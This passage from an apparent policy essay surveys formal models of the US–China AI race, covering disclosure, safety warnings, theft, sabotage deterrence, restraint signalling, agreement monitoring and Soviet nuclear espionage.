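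where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance gives a large advantage. If k is higher by 0.2, the state ahead wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

Decisiveness (m) matters most when the states are equally capable. If both know they are equal, one can solve the model by hand, and each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity, or full safety if that number is above 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they take every precaution when m is 2. Their safety falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and to 0.22 when m is 10, which means a 78% chance of disaster.

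Telling states about each other's capability therefore leads them to ease off if they are far apart, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing its lead and the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners, but to press harder and drop precautions if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6.

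The switch happens because well-informed states respond more to a change in decisiveness. When luck matters more, two states that know they are level gain less from each precaution they drop, so they quickly become more careful. A state that can't see its rival bases its choice on its strength relative to a typical rival, and changes its behavior less. The value of 6 is specific to the simulation. At the same settings, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49% with or without knowledge of the rival. So secrecy isn't necessarily much safer even in a very decisive race.

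Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend their model so that the losing state can cause accidents, as it could if both sides test dangerous systems during the race. This raises the risk whatever the states know, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. The extended model seems to fit AI better than the basic one does, since both Chinese and American systems are already in use.

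Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with 40 of its own. They conclude that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Their example of openness between close rivals is the satellite Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

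The missile case fits the theory less well than this suggests. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its buildup came after it knew it was far ahead, when the model predicts it would ease off. Missile counts are also a poor measure of risk in a model about safety precautions.

In this model, whether the United States and China would be safer knowing more about each other depends on how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress and know what it takes to succeed. They warned in 2023 that media excitement about language models could add to the danger, since experts thought transformative AI was decades away. That forecast is less reassuring now that progress has been so fast. If Chris McGuire is right that very rapid progress may be starting, news that China is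 only a few months behind could be dangerous. If luck and unexplored ideas still matter a lot, more openness would probably help.

### Warnings that give away progress

In both models, what a state knows about its rival is taken as given. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) studies a laboratory that has found a dangerous ability in its own AI and can choose whether to warn the public. A warning would let defenders act, for instance by patching vulnerable software, but it would also suggest to competitors that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced laboratories find such abilities more often. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, though that announcement also revealed some progress directly because it included test results.

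The warning in the model proves that the hazard is real without revealing methods or performance. A rival laboratory then decides whether to chase, which means bringing forward its next research investment. Proof of the hazard makes chasing look riskier, but news of progress makes it look more valuable because the model assumes that the rival can still catch up. The rival chases if it thinks the warning is likely enough to have come from an advanced laboratory.

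The laboratory benefits from issuing a warning through a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, and through any subsidy or good publicity. It weighs these benefits against the cost of preparing the report, which varies from case to case, and the loss it would suffer from a chase. An advanced laboratory has a lead to protect, so it loses more from a chase and keeps quiet more often.

Suppose that 60% of hazards come from advanced laboratories, and that the rival is willing to chase if the chance that it is facing one is at least 50%. A chase costs an advanced laboratory 2 and any other laboratory 1. Let the cost of reporting be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Among 1,000 discovered hazards, 600 of them at advanced laboratories, the model gives:

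| | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from advanced laboratories | 30 | 60 |
| Warnings from other laboratories | 30 | 60 |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a chase after each warning | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total chases | 15 | 60 |

Doubling the reward quadruples the number of chases, although the rival's belief about who issues warnings stays the same. If the reward doubled and the rival still chased a quarter of the time, advanced laboratories would report whenever the cost was below 1.5, and the others whenever it was below 1.75. Advanced laboratories would then issue 90 warnings and the others 70, so 56% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would want to chase every time. But if it did, an advanced laboratory would lose as much from the chase as it gained from the reward, so they would all keep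 quiet and no warning would be worth chasing.

The only stable outcome is between these two. A rival chases only some of the time if it is indifferent between chasing and not chasing, which requires its belief to be exactly at its threshold of 0.5. A bigger reward would bring in more of the advanced laboratories and raise that belief, so the rival would chase more often until enough of them dropped out to return the belief to 0.5. The number of warnings and the chance that each one leads to a chase both grow in proportion to the reward. Total chases therefore grow with the square of the reward, up to a reward of 4, where every warning leads to a chase.

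An official who subsidized warnings and then checked whether they were true, or whether they came from unusually advanced laboratories, would notice nothing wrong. Ding shows that the belief stays exactly constant only if everyone knows the rival's threshold. If the threshold varies in ways that outsiders can't see, the belief rises somewhat with the reward, but more chasing still limits the increase.

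A warning can reduce the risk of an accident even if it sometimes leads a rival to chase. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, it will accept being chased only when the warning reduces the overall risk. If it also gains subsidies or publicity, it may warn even when doing so increases that risk. In one of Ding's numerical cases, defenders' response to a warning lowers the probability of an accident by three percentage points and a chase raises it by four. Warnings then increase the overall risk if the rival chases more than 75% of the time.

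Ding's remedy is to let laboratories warn defenders in confidence as well as in public. In the same case, this cuts the chance of a chase after a public warning from 61% to 8%. If the rival chased more often than that, all advanced laboratories would report in confidence, and public warnings would come only from laboratories not worth chasing. The confidential channel also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

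There is some evidence that AI companies react to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's statement that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumors concerned mathematics, not a hazard, and one episode is not enough to estimate how often companies chase.

### When news of a lead discourages the rival

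In Ding's model, the rival tries to catch up only if it has a realistic chance of succeeding. If the lead were insurmountable, Ding notes, learning of the leader's progress would make the rival less willing to invest.

Kocourek's model, which Kocourek and Kováč developed further in 2026, shows how both reactions can occur in one race. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each chooses how hard to work, and working harder makes a breakthrough more likely at any moment but costs more. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing any technology, but it has no way to prove that it hasn't made one.

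In the model, with a patent worth 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and both firms' progress public, a firm with no breakthrough works at a rate of 0.35 if its rival has none either, but at only 0.25 if the rival has one. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its rate from 0.47 to 0.70 when it learns that its rival has one too, because the two are now level.

A firm should therefore reveal its success only if its rival probably hasn't succeeded and probably won't soon. Kocourek finds that firms reveal a breakthrough immediately when research is hard and never when it is easy. When the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would rather the other reveal first, and each chooses at random whether to reveal. Once one has revealed, the other always keeps its own success secret.

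Ding describes a related model by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in which reaching a milestone shows a rival that the goal is feasible, which encourages it, but also that the discloser has a wider lead, which discourages it. Firms disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, shows that a leader may publish results even when they help its rival technically, because publishing signals that the leader is committed to the project and may persuade the rival to leave.

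Drug companies provide a real-world test because they often announce clinical trial results before a drug is ready. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses project-level data to examine whether such announcements deter or encourage competitors, depending on the announcing company's strength. In some cases, the announcements deterred competitors from investing in the same area of medicine. But a drug company can move its money to another disease, while an AI company has no similar alternative to the general-purpose models that all its competitors are building.

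In frontier AI, advances come quickly, and several companies often make similar ones within months of each other. By Kocourek's reasoning, companies should hide their progress under these conditions. They still release new models frequently, but they have to do so to attract customers, so the releases are weak evidence that they expect to discourage rivals.

### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

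Visibility can also make restraint possible, because a state that sees its rival speed up can respond. That cannot happen in the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., where each competitor chooses a level of safety only once. Emery-Xu et al. acknowledge that information could play a more helpful role if states could make agreements and adjust to each other's behavior over time.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that may hold back to let safety research catch up. In one version, each firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed period before deploying it, and the other firm can see only deployed models. Both firms advance at the pace of safety research, and each threatens to race if it ever sees the other go faster.

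The delay weakens the threat because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and if it then keeps racing, the rival can't close the gap. Whether the firms hold back despite the delay depends on how likely disaster is. If it is unlikely enough, they won't hold back however quickly they see each other's progress. Each firm holds back even when it could race unseen if disaster is likely enough to make racing too dangerous. Between these extremes, restraint breaks down once the delay exceeds a certain length.

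One can calculate that maximum with the settings from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, in which safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Suppose the hazard rate, meaning the risk of disaster per unit of time, is constant whenever deployed AI is ahead of safety. Restraint is then impossible at a rate below 0.5, and at a rate of 1 or more it survives any delay. At 0.6 it survives a delay of up to 0.09 time units, and at 0.9 a delay of up to 0.61, though these units don't correspond to months. Monitoring therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

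In this version, profits and risk both begin at deployment. But a company can use an internal model to speed up its own research, and the model can cause harm before customers see it. The faster research would make a hidden lead worth more than Fudenberg and Koh assume and restraint harder to sustain, but the added risk would give companies more reason to hold back.

A delay of this kind already separates the United States and China. CAISI's July comparison shows how much an unreleased model can widen a gap, but the comparison was possible only because Anthropic had given outsiders access. American officials can study a Chinese open-weight model in detail once it is released, but they learn very little about its successor. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside companies and report on internal progress. Between two governments, that would mean letting in evaluators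 the other side trusts.

Fudenberg and Koh view transparency more favorably than Armstrong and colleagues, but the results are compatible. A state that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners now, but also a reason not to if it expects the rival to notice and respond. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the states can respond in time and whether they expect the contest to continue. A state that expected the first breakthrough to decide the contest would care little about what its rival did afterwards.

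### Companies speak, but countries bear the consequences

Only Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote mainly about states. Ding, Kocourek, Gill, and Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms or laboratories, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could be either.

States are probably harder to discourage than firms. A firm that learns it is far behind can limit its losses by abandoning the project, but a government that fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage would still face that rival after quitting. News of a large American lead might therefore prompt an emergency effort in China, where Kocourek's model would predict less effort. This argument is weaker if Kyle Chan is right that China's leaders mainly want useful applications.

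In the United States, a company usually decides whether to reveal progress, and it bears only part of the harm if China reacts. In the earlier example from Ding's model, with a reward of 1, if companies bear only half the loss from a chase, the number of warnings stays at 60 but the number of chases doubles to 30, because the rival has to chase twice as often to keep the same number of advanced laboratories quiet.

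On the other hand, an American company's warning also reaches its American competitors, and they may be the ones who speed up. That would extend America's lead over China but make the race more dangerous. Defenders in both countries can also use the warning, so China would get some of the safety benefit.

A government may also struggle to make others believe its claims about progress. Kocourek and Ding both assume that disclosing progress also proves it, which is reasonable for a released AI model that anyone can test. A statement about an unreleased model is closer to Khrushchev's boast, and the other side may reasonably suspect exaggeration or concealment. If a rival government does believe the statement, it has options that a competing firm normally lacks, including attacking the project.

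## Formal models of theft and sabotage

The models of sharing and disclosure leave out theft and sabotage. Theft gives the laggard some of what the leader has, and sabotage slows the leader down. The prospect of either changes how hard the two states race and how much they can safely reveal to each other.

### How theft changes the stakes

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, a tie 40 and losing 0. If the loser steals a copy of the winner's system, the race ends in a tie. When the chance of theft is t, the winner's expected payoff is 100 − 60t and the loser's is 40t. The stake, meaning the difference between these payoffs, is 100(1 − t).

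| Chance of theft | Winner expects | Loser expects | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 85 | 10 | 75 |
| 50% | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 55 | 30 | 25 |

A 50% chance of theft halves the stake, which is the difference between the winner's and the loser's expected payoffs. Each 10-percentage-point cut in the chance of theft raises the winner's expected payoff by 6 and lowers the loser's by 4, so the stake grows by 10.

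Better security can therefore strengthen the motive to race. For example, if a state values winning at 100, a crash program that raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points is worth 20 with perfect security, but only 10 with a 50% chance of theft. If the program costs 15, it is worth more than it costs only when the chance of theft is below 25%, so cutting that chance from 50% to 20% could lead the state to start the program.

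American security affects Chinese incentives too. If American systems become harder to steal but Chinese systems do not, each 10-point cut in the chance of theft raises the American stake by 6, because an American victory is worth more, and the Chinese stake by 4, because a Chinese defeat is worse.

A leader can be more cautious when less is at stake. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 and faces full enmity runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a 50% chance of theft, the winner gets 70 and the loser 20, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.71 and lowers the risk to 58%.

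*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in a game where two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make their system safe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for both states to prefer pausing.

The figures above show roughly how large this effect is. Suppose two states are equally capable and a state that races alone always comes first. Without theft, racing alone is worth 85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe, while a joint pause, after which either state may win, is worth 50. A state therefore prefers the pause if the harm exceeds 233. With a 50% chance of theft, a harm of 97 is enough.

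These calculations don't count the harm theft does by putting a second developer at the frontier, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. A second developer adds to Bostrom's concern that leaders may be unable to pause without losing their lead.

Weak security can also reduce the incentive to invest. Suppose a state that spends 60 is sure to build a system first. The system is worth 100 to a state that has it alone, but only 40 to each state if the rival steals it. At a 50% chance of theft, the builder can expect 10 after costs, while a state that lets its rival build the system and then tries to steal it can expect 20. Building is the better choice only if the chance of theft is below 40%. The risk of theft probably discourages companies less than this example suggests, because they can earn money from a model before anyone copies it.

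The two states may also disagree about whether security is desirable. If both are equally exposed to theft, a state with less than a 40% chance of winning the race benefits from the exposure, because it values a tie more than its chance of winning. A state that is far behind would therefore have little interest in an agreement to protect both sides' secrets.

Real thefts would seldom produce an exact tie. With fewer chips than the US, China could run fewer copies of a stolen model, and it would still have to develop the next model itself. Theft would then reduce the stake by less than it does in the example.

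### Knowledge that leaks gradually

Stolen weights can close a gap overnight, but rivals also learn steadily by hiring researchers, reading papers and studying products. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan combines all these channels into one term. In the simplest version of the model, the laggard's progress each month is

a + δG,

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that leakage closes each month. In the full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows and AI helps with the work.

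If the leader stops, the laggard catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. The lead as analysts usually measure it is shorter. For a laggard that had been keeping pace, it is G/(a + δG) months. The difference arises because a laggard that copies a stationary leader has less and less left to copy, and has to cover the last stretch through its own research.

Gan assumes that the leader is about six months ahead and that the laggard would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Together they imply that leakage supplies about 80% of the laggard's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. These shares depend on the assumption that catching up takes 12 months, so they do not measure how much China copies.

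For a lead of a given length, the leader can pause for longer when leakage is heavy, because a laggard that keeps up by copying, rather than through its own research, slows down when the leader stops. With no leakage and as much computing power as the leader, a laggard six months behind would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

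The United States and China are probably somewhere between these cases. Gan's main calibration assumes that the laggard's own research is as strong as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would make it. Parrack estimates that China has a ninth of America's computing capacity, which implies about 11%. At that level, Gan's intermediate cases suggest that a six-month lead would give the United States between 7.6 and 9.1 months. This answers part of tilmanr and Schaeffer's question about an American slowdown, but only if China uses its chips as efficiently as the United States and devotes the same share of them to research.

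Leakage stops when the gap closes. In the simple version, a leader that advances at a steady speed v, at least as fast as the laggard's own research speed a, therefore keeps its lead, and the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where δ is the leakage rate. In the main calibration, the leader needs less than 1% of its computing power to maintain that speed.

Gan also compares ways of lengthening the 12 months. Halving the rate of leakage, which represents better protection of algorithmic secrets, adds 2.9 months. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3; both represent chip controls. The three changes differ in size and the model omits their costs, so the comparison does not show that security is the better investment. A 10% cut in either leakage or the laggard's own research adds about 0.6 months.

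In Gan's scenario, halving leakage lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 29% to 18%, but only if the leader uses the extra time to pause for as long as it can and work on safety. The earlier example suggests that it might not. Better security also makes victory more valuable, so the leader might prefer to use the time to extend its lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

A government racing to build superintelligence might try to prevent theft with a closed national project like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a project would defeat its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and governments understand this. If foreign spies can get into the project, rivals keep pace and the race achieves little, but if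 they can't, a rival facing permanent defeat has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. The rival might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but they think this is unlikely to work for a project that needs huge data centers, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. Or the rival might believe that it could still win. That would remove its motive to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

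This argument is strongest when theft either succeeds or fails completely. A rival that can steal some of the leader's knowledge may remain behind but still hope to catch up, which gives it less reason to fight. The argument also requires strong premises, since a government that expects AI to bring gradual economic growth would have little reason to bomb a rival over it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability q should hold back too if

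10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which requires only that q exceed one in nine. This is why they think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

This result depends on the low value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 10 or more, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

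*Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from less favorable payoffs: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is then the best choice whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage might be hard to obtain. Rivals could interfere, and the very rapid progress needed for a large lead would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI.

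If racing alone is worth 3, a state facing a restrained rival does equally well by racing or holding back, but a state facing a rival that races does better by racing. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. If racing alone were worth 2, a state would hold back if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same. A high chance of theft could lower the value this much, since it makes a solitary victory less valuable.

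### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The danger of attack that worries Katzke and Futerman could also keep the two states from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have reason to disable the project first. A state that expects sabotage will not try. On the scale used above, a project that costs 30 and would otherwise be certain to win is not worth starting once the chance of sabotage exceeds 70%.

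Hendrycks and colleagues list attacks in order of severity. A state would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as getting insiders to tamper with training data or degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

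The paper argues that a state probably could not protect itself. Building a very large data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

They also oppose trying to keep AI secrets from other superpowers. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send talent abroad. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and rogue employees, but they worry less about a rival's spies because they think deterrence depends on each state knowing what the other is building.

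Of the attacks on the list, the covert ones are the least likely to start a war, but they are also poor deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. A developer that blames bad luck for a failed run will try again. Sabotage can discourage another attempt only if the developer suspects it, and a developer that suspects sabotage may retaliate.

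Skeptics include Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Several of the objections concern visibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, notes that the standoff is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and can damage them. Security would have to keep out terrorists but let in foreign intelligence services, and nobody has shown how to maintain that level of security. A state also needs to announce a limit that others can recognize and that it can monitor. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that proposals to stop AI projects by force rest on a related assumption that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

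Hendrycks and colleagues argue that spying on AI companies is currently easy. They write that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most of them. They also think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, because a state that shows its data centers are harmless is less likely to lose them.

Another objection is that developers could spread their work across many sites. Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any particular building. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that sabotage would delay advanced AI but not prevent it. As methods improve and developers learn to train models across scattered sites, a state could eventually pass today's frontier without a large data center that others could attack.

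Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a period in which states could agree on inspections, and do not claim that it would last forever. They suggest that inspections would still work when AI needs fewer chips. A delay could help safety research, but it does not settle what happens if the states have not agreed by the time dispersed projects become practical.

The most serious worry is escalation. If projects use AI to fix software flaws and guard their buildings, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working. That would leave the threat of missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. A state might strike the wrong data center because its rival had moved the real project elsewhere. Deterrence also fails if a leader does not know, or does not believe, that going ahead with a project will bring an attack.

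To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on what each kind of attack would mean, developing better cyberweapons so that nobody needs missiles, and building data centers far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* adds, in favor of deterrence, that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, but it does not settle which risk is greater.

The threat of attack would probably affect the United States and China unequally. American developers have many more data centers, which gives an attacker more targets but also gives developers more places to continue their work. China has less to lose from an exchange of attacks on frontier projects because it is behind. No attack could retrieve Chinese open-weight models from the people who have downloaded them.

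### A game about restraint

A leader might avoid an attack by convincing its rival that it has no aggressive plans. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could do this, using a game with four steps:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which.
2. The leader sends a signal, such as a promise or a payment, with a cost of m.
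3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each state c.
4. If there is no attack, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival. Using it is worth V to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival more than c.

Suppose the chance to dominate a rival is worth V = 100 to an aggressive leader, and an attack would mean a loss of c = 15 for either type of leader. A restrained leader would pay up to 15 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive one would pay up to 115 because it would also gain that chance. An aggressive leader will therefore match any payment a restrained leader is willing to make, so spending money alone cannot prove that a leader is restrained.

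If the leader incurs a penalty m only when it breaks its promise by using its advantage, even an aggressive leader will hold back when m is at least V, which is 100 in this case. The rival still does not know which kind of leader it faces, but it can expect either kind to hold back.

Finding a penalty that large is hard. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be enough, because a state that could dominate all the others might not care what they think. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Patell and Guest acknowledge that an American government with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, and that Washington is very unlikely to agree to such a plan today.

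A restrained leading country may also become aggressive after a change of government. If the probability that this happens by the time it gains its advantage is p, the rival refrains from attacking only if p is no greater than the cost of attacking, c, divided by the rival's loss from domination. With a cost of 15 and a loss of 100, the limit is 15%. An American president's promise of restraint would therefore have to reassure China about later presidents too.

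The game assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage unless the rival attacks, which is harsher than reality. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival may doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would use it to threaten other states' survival. A rival that considers each of these conditions 50% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at 12.5%, and modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack.

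### What disclosure does to safe and dangerous projects

A rival's decision to attack also depends on what it knows about a particular project. Suppose that a decisive advantage for the leader would cost the rival 100, that an attack costs 15, and that an attack succeeds 60% of the time. If d is the probability that the project will bring a decisive advantage, the rival attacks when

d × 0.6 × 100 > 15,

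which means when d is above 25%. A hidden project that the rival considers 30% likely to be decisive is worth attacking, since the expected benefit is 18. If the developer can show that the true figure is 10%, the benefit is only 6 and the rival leaves the project alone.

Now suppose that half of all projects are harmless, with a 10% chance of being decisive, and half are dangerous, with a 50% chance. A rival that cannot tell them apart assumes each has a 30% chance and is willing to attack any of them. Openness protects the harmless projects but not the dangerous ones, because the expected benefit from attacking a dangerous project rises from 18 to 30 once the rival knows it is dangerous.

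If every harmless project opens up, the rival can conclude that any closed project is dangerous without seeing inside it. This conclusion is weaker if developers have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets. But even if half of the harmless projects stay closed, the rival puts the chance that a closed project is dangerous at about 37%, which is still high enough for it to attack. A company that guards its methods only for commercial reasons could therefore become a target.

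More openness can also cause attacks. If four out of five projects are harmless, the average chance is 18%, and the rival attacks none of them if all stay closed. If the harmless ones open up, the rival can tell which projects are dangerous and attacks those. Whether that is good depends on whether one fears the dangerous projects or the attacks more.

The prospect of theft can make an attack less attractive. With a 50% chance of stealing the winner's system, the loser in the first example expected 20 instead of 0, so defeat would leave it 80 worse off instead of 100. For the hidden project with a 30% chance, the expected benefit of an attack falls from 18 to 14.4, just below the cost of attacking. A leader that made theft impossible would therefore restore the motive to attack, which is a small-scale version of the trade-off in *The Manhattan Trap*.

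Disclosure can also alarm a rival by revealing something it had not suspected. Patell and Guest consider new rules for Special Access Programs, which protect the most sensitive American military secrets. Closer oversight of AI-derived weapons could show restraint, but it could also suggest that the Pentagon expects to have such weapons soon.

### What inspectors learn about targets

An inspection changes an attack's chance of success as well as the rival's beliefs. If inspectors find that a project has a 20% chance of bringing a decisive advantage, an attack with the original 60% success rate has an expected benefit of 12, which is too low to justify attacking. But the inspectors may also have learned where the power lines run, which software the cluster uses and who has access to it. If that knowledge raises the success rate to 80%, the expected benefit rises to 16 and the rival attacks.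 A project with a 10% chance would still be safe, because even an attack that was certain to succeed would have an expected benefit of only 10.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this conflict between transparency and security the main reason arms control is rare. In Katzke and Futerman's summary of their argument, monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. If no level of monitoring does both, states may prefer an expensive arms race.

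Katzke and Futerman think the conflict would be mild for superintelligence. They cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military and civilian uses apart and when the technology is not spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. A superintelligence project would need unusually large data centers, which satellites can see. The developer could train its models away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would have no reason to visit those computers.

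This is optimistic for general-purpose models. A developer can use the same chips to train a new model, serve customers and run military software, so a satellite image of a large data center does not show how the chips are being used. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect verification to become harder if developers can train such systems across many sites or with far fewer chips.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to be confident that the AI systems it knows about are not dangerous, and also that there are no others. Ruling out a covert project requires tracking large numbers of chips across the country. Even checking the known systems is difficult if the developer wants to keep its training methods secret. The rival would also need to know that nobody had removed a system's safeguards after an inspection.

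Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative. An AI could examine code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. Each state would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system.

The agreement game in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much the cost of monitoring matters. Two countries agree to pause AI development, but either could break the agreement with a covert project. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 before monitoring costs if both comply, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it starts racing too, and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches about 32%. At the start of the pause, the other country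 has 12 months to detect cheating, so fairly light monitoring is enough to deter it.

That period shrinks because both countries keep acquiring chips. After two years, a covert project in the lagging country could catch up with the paused leader in 5.7 months, so monitoring would have to be about twice as intensive to have the same chance of detecting it in time. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating and will not accept a monitoring burden greater than that. With Gan's figures, which illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

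If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would still be worthwhile after 31 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. If each country thought that exposing its secrets and targets was as costly as the monitoring itself, the total cost would double, and in this example there would be no agreement.

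## What nuclear history shows about secrets, spies and shared technology

Governments have already faced many of the choices in these models with nuclear weapons, and historians know roughly what followed. The comparison with AI is limited because bomb material was scarce and inspectors could weigh it, governments owned the secrets, and nobody could copy a bomb like a file.

### What spying saved the Soviet Union

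Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain planned to build an atomic bomb, almost a year before the United States set up the Manhattan Project to build one. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project's Los Alamos laboratory with a British team in 1944. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet program, reports that Fuchs passed on a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions and the implosion method, which uses ordinary explosives to compress nuclear material until it detonates. Theodore Hall, a second Los Alamos physicist, independently supplied much of the same information, which helped because Soviet leaders feared disinformation. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

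Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb program range from nothing to three years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years in a 1950 interview covered in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The US Energy Department's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)* (OSTI) says at least 12 to 18 months. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, a saving of two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. These are all expert judgments that can't be tested. If spying saved one to three years, it shortened the American monopoly by between a fifth and two-fifths.

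The Soviets still had to build an industry to produce the plutonium. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at a Russian weapons laboratory who writes admiringly of the project, reports that the country mined only seven tons of uranium in ore concentrates in 1945. Its first plutonium-producing reactor needed 150 tons of uranium and more than 1,000 tons of very pure graphite, and 45,000 people helped build the complex that housed it. The plutonium parts for the first bomb were ready only in August 1949, the month of the test, so having the design earlier would not have brought the test forward.

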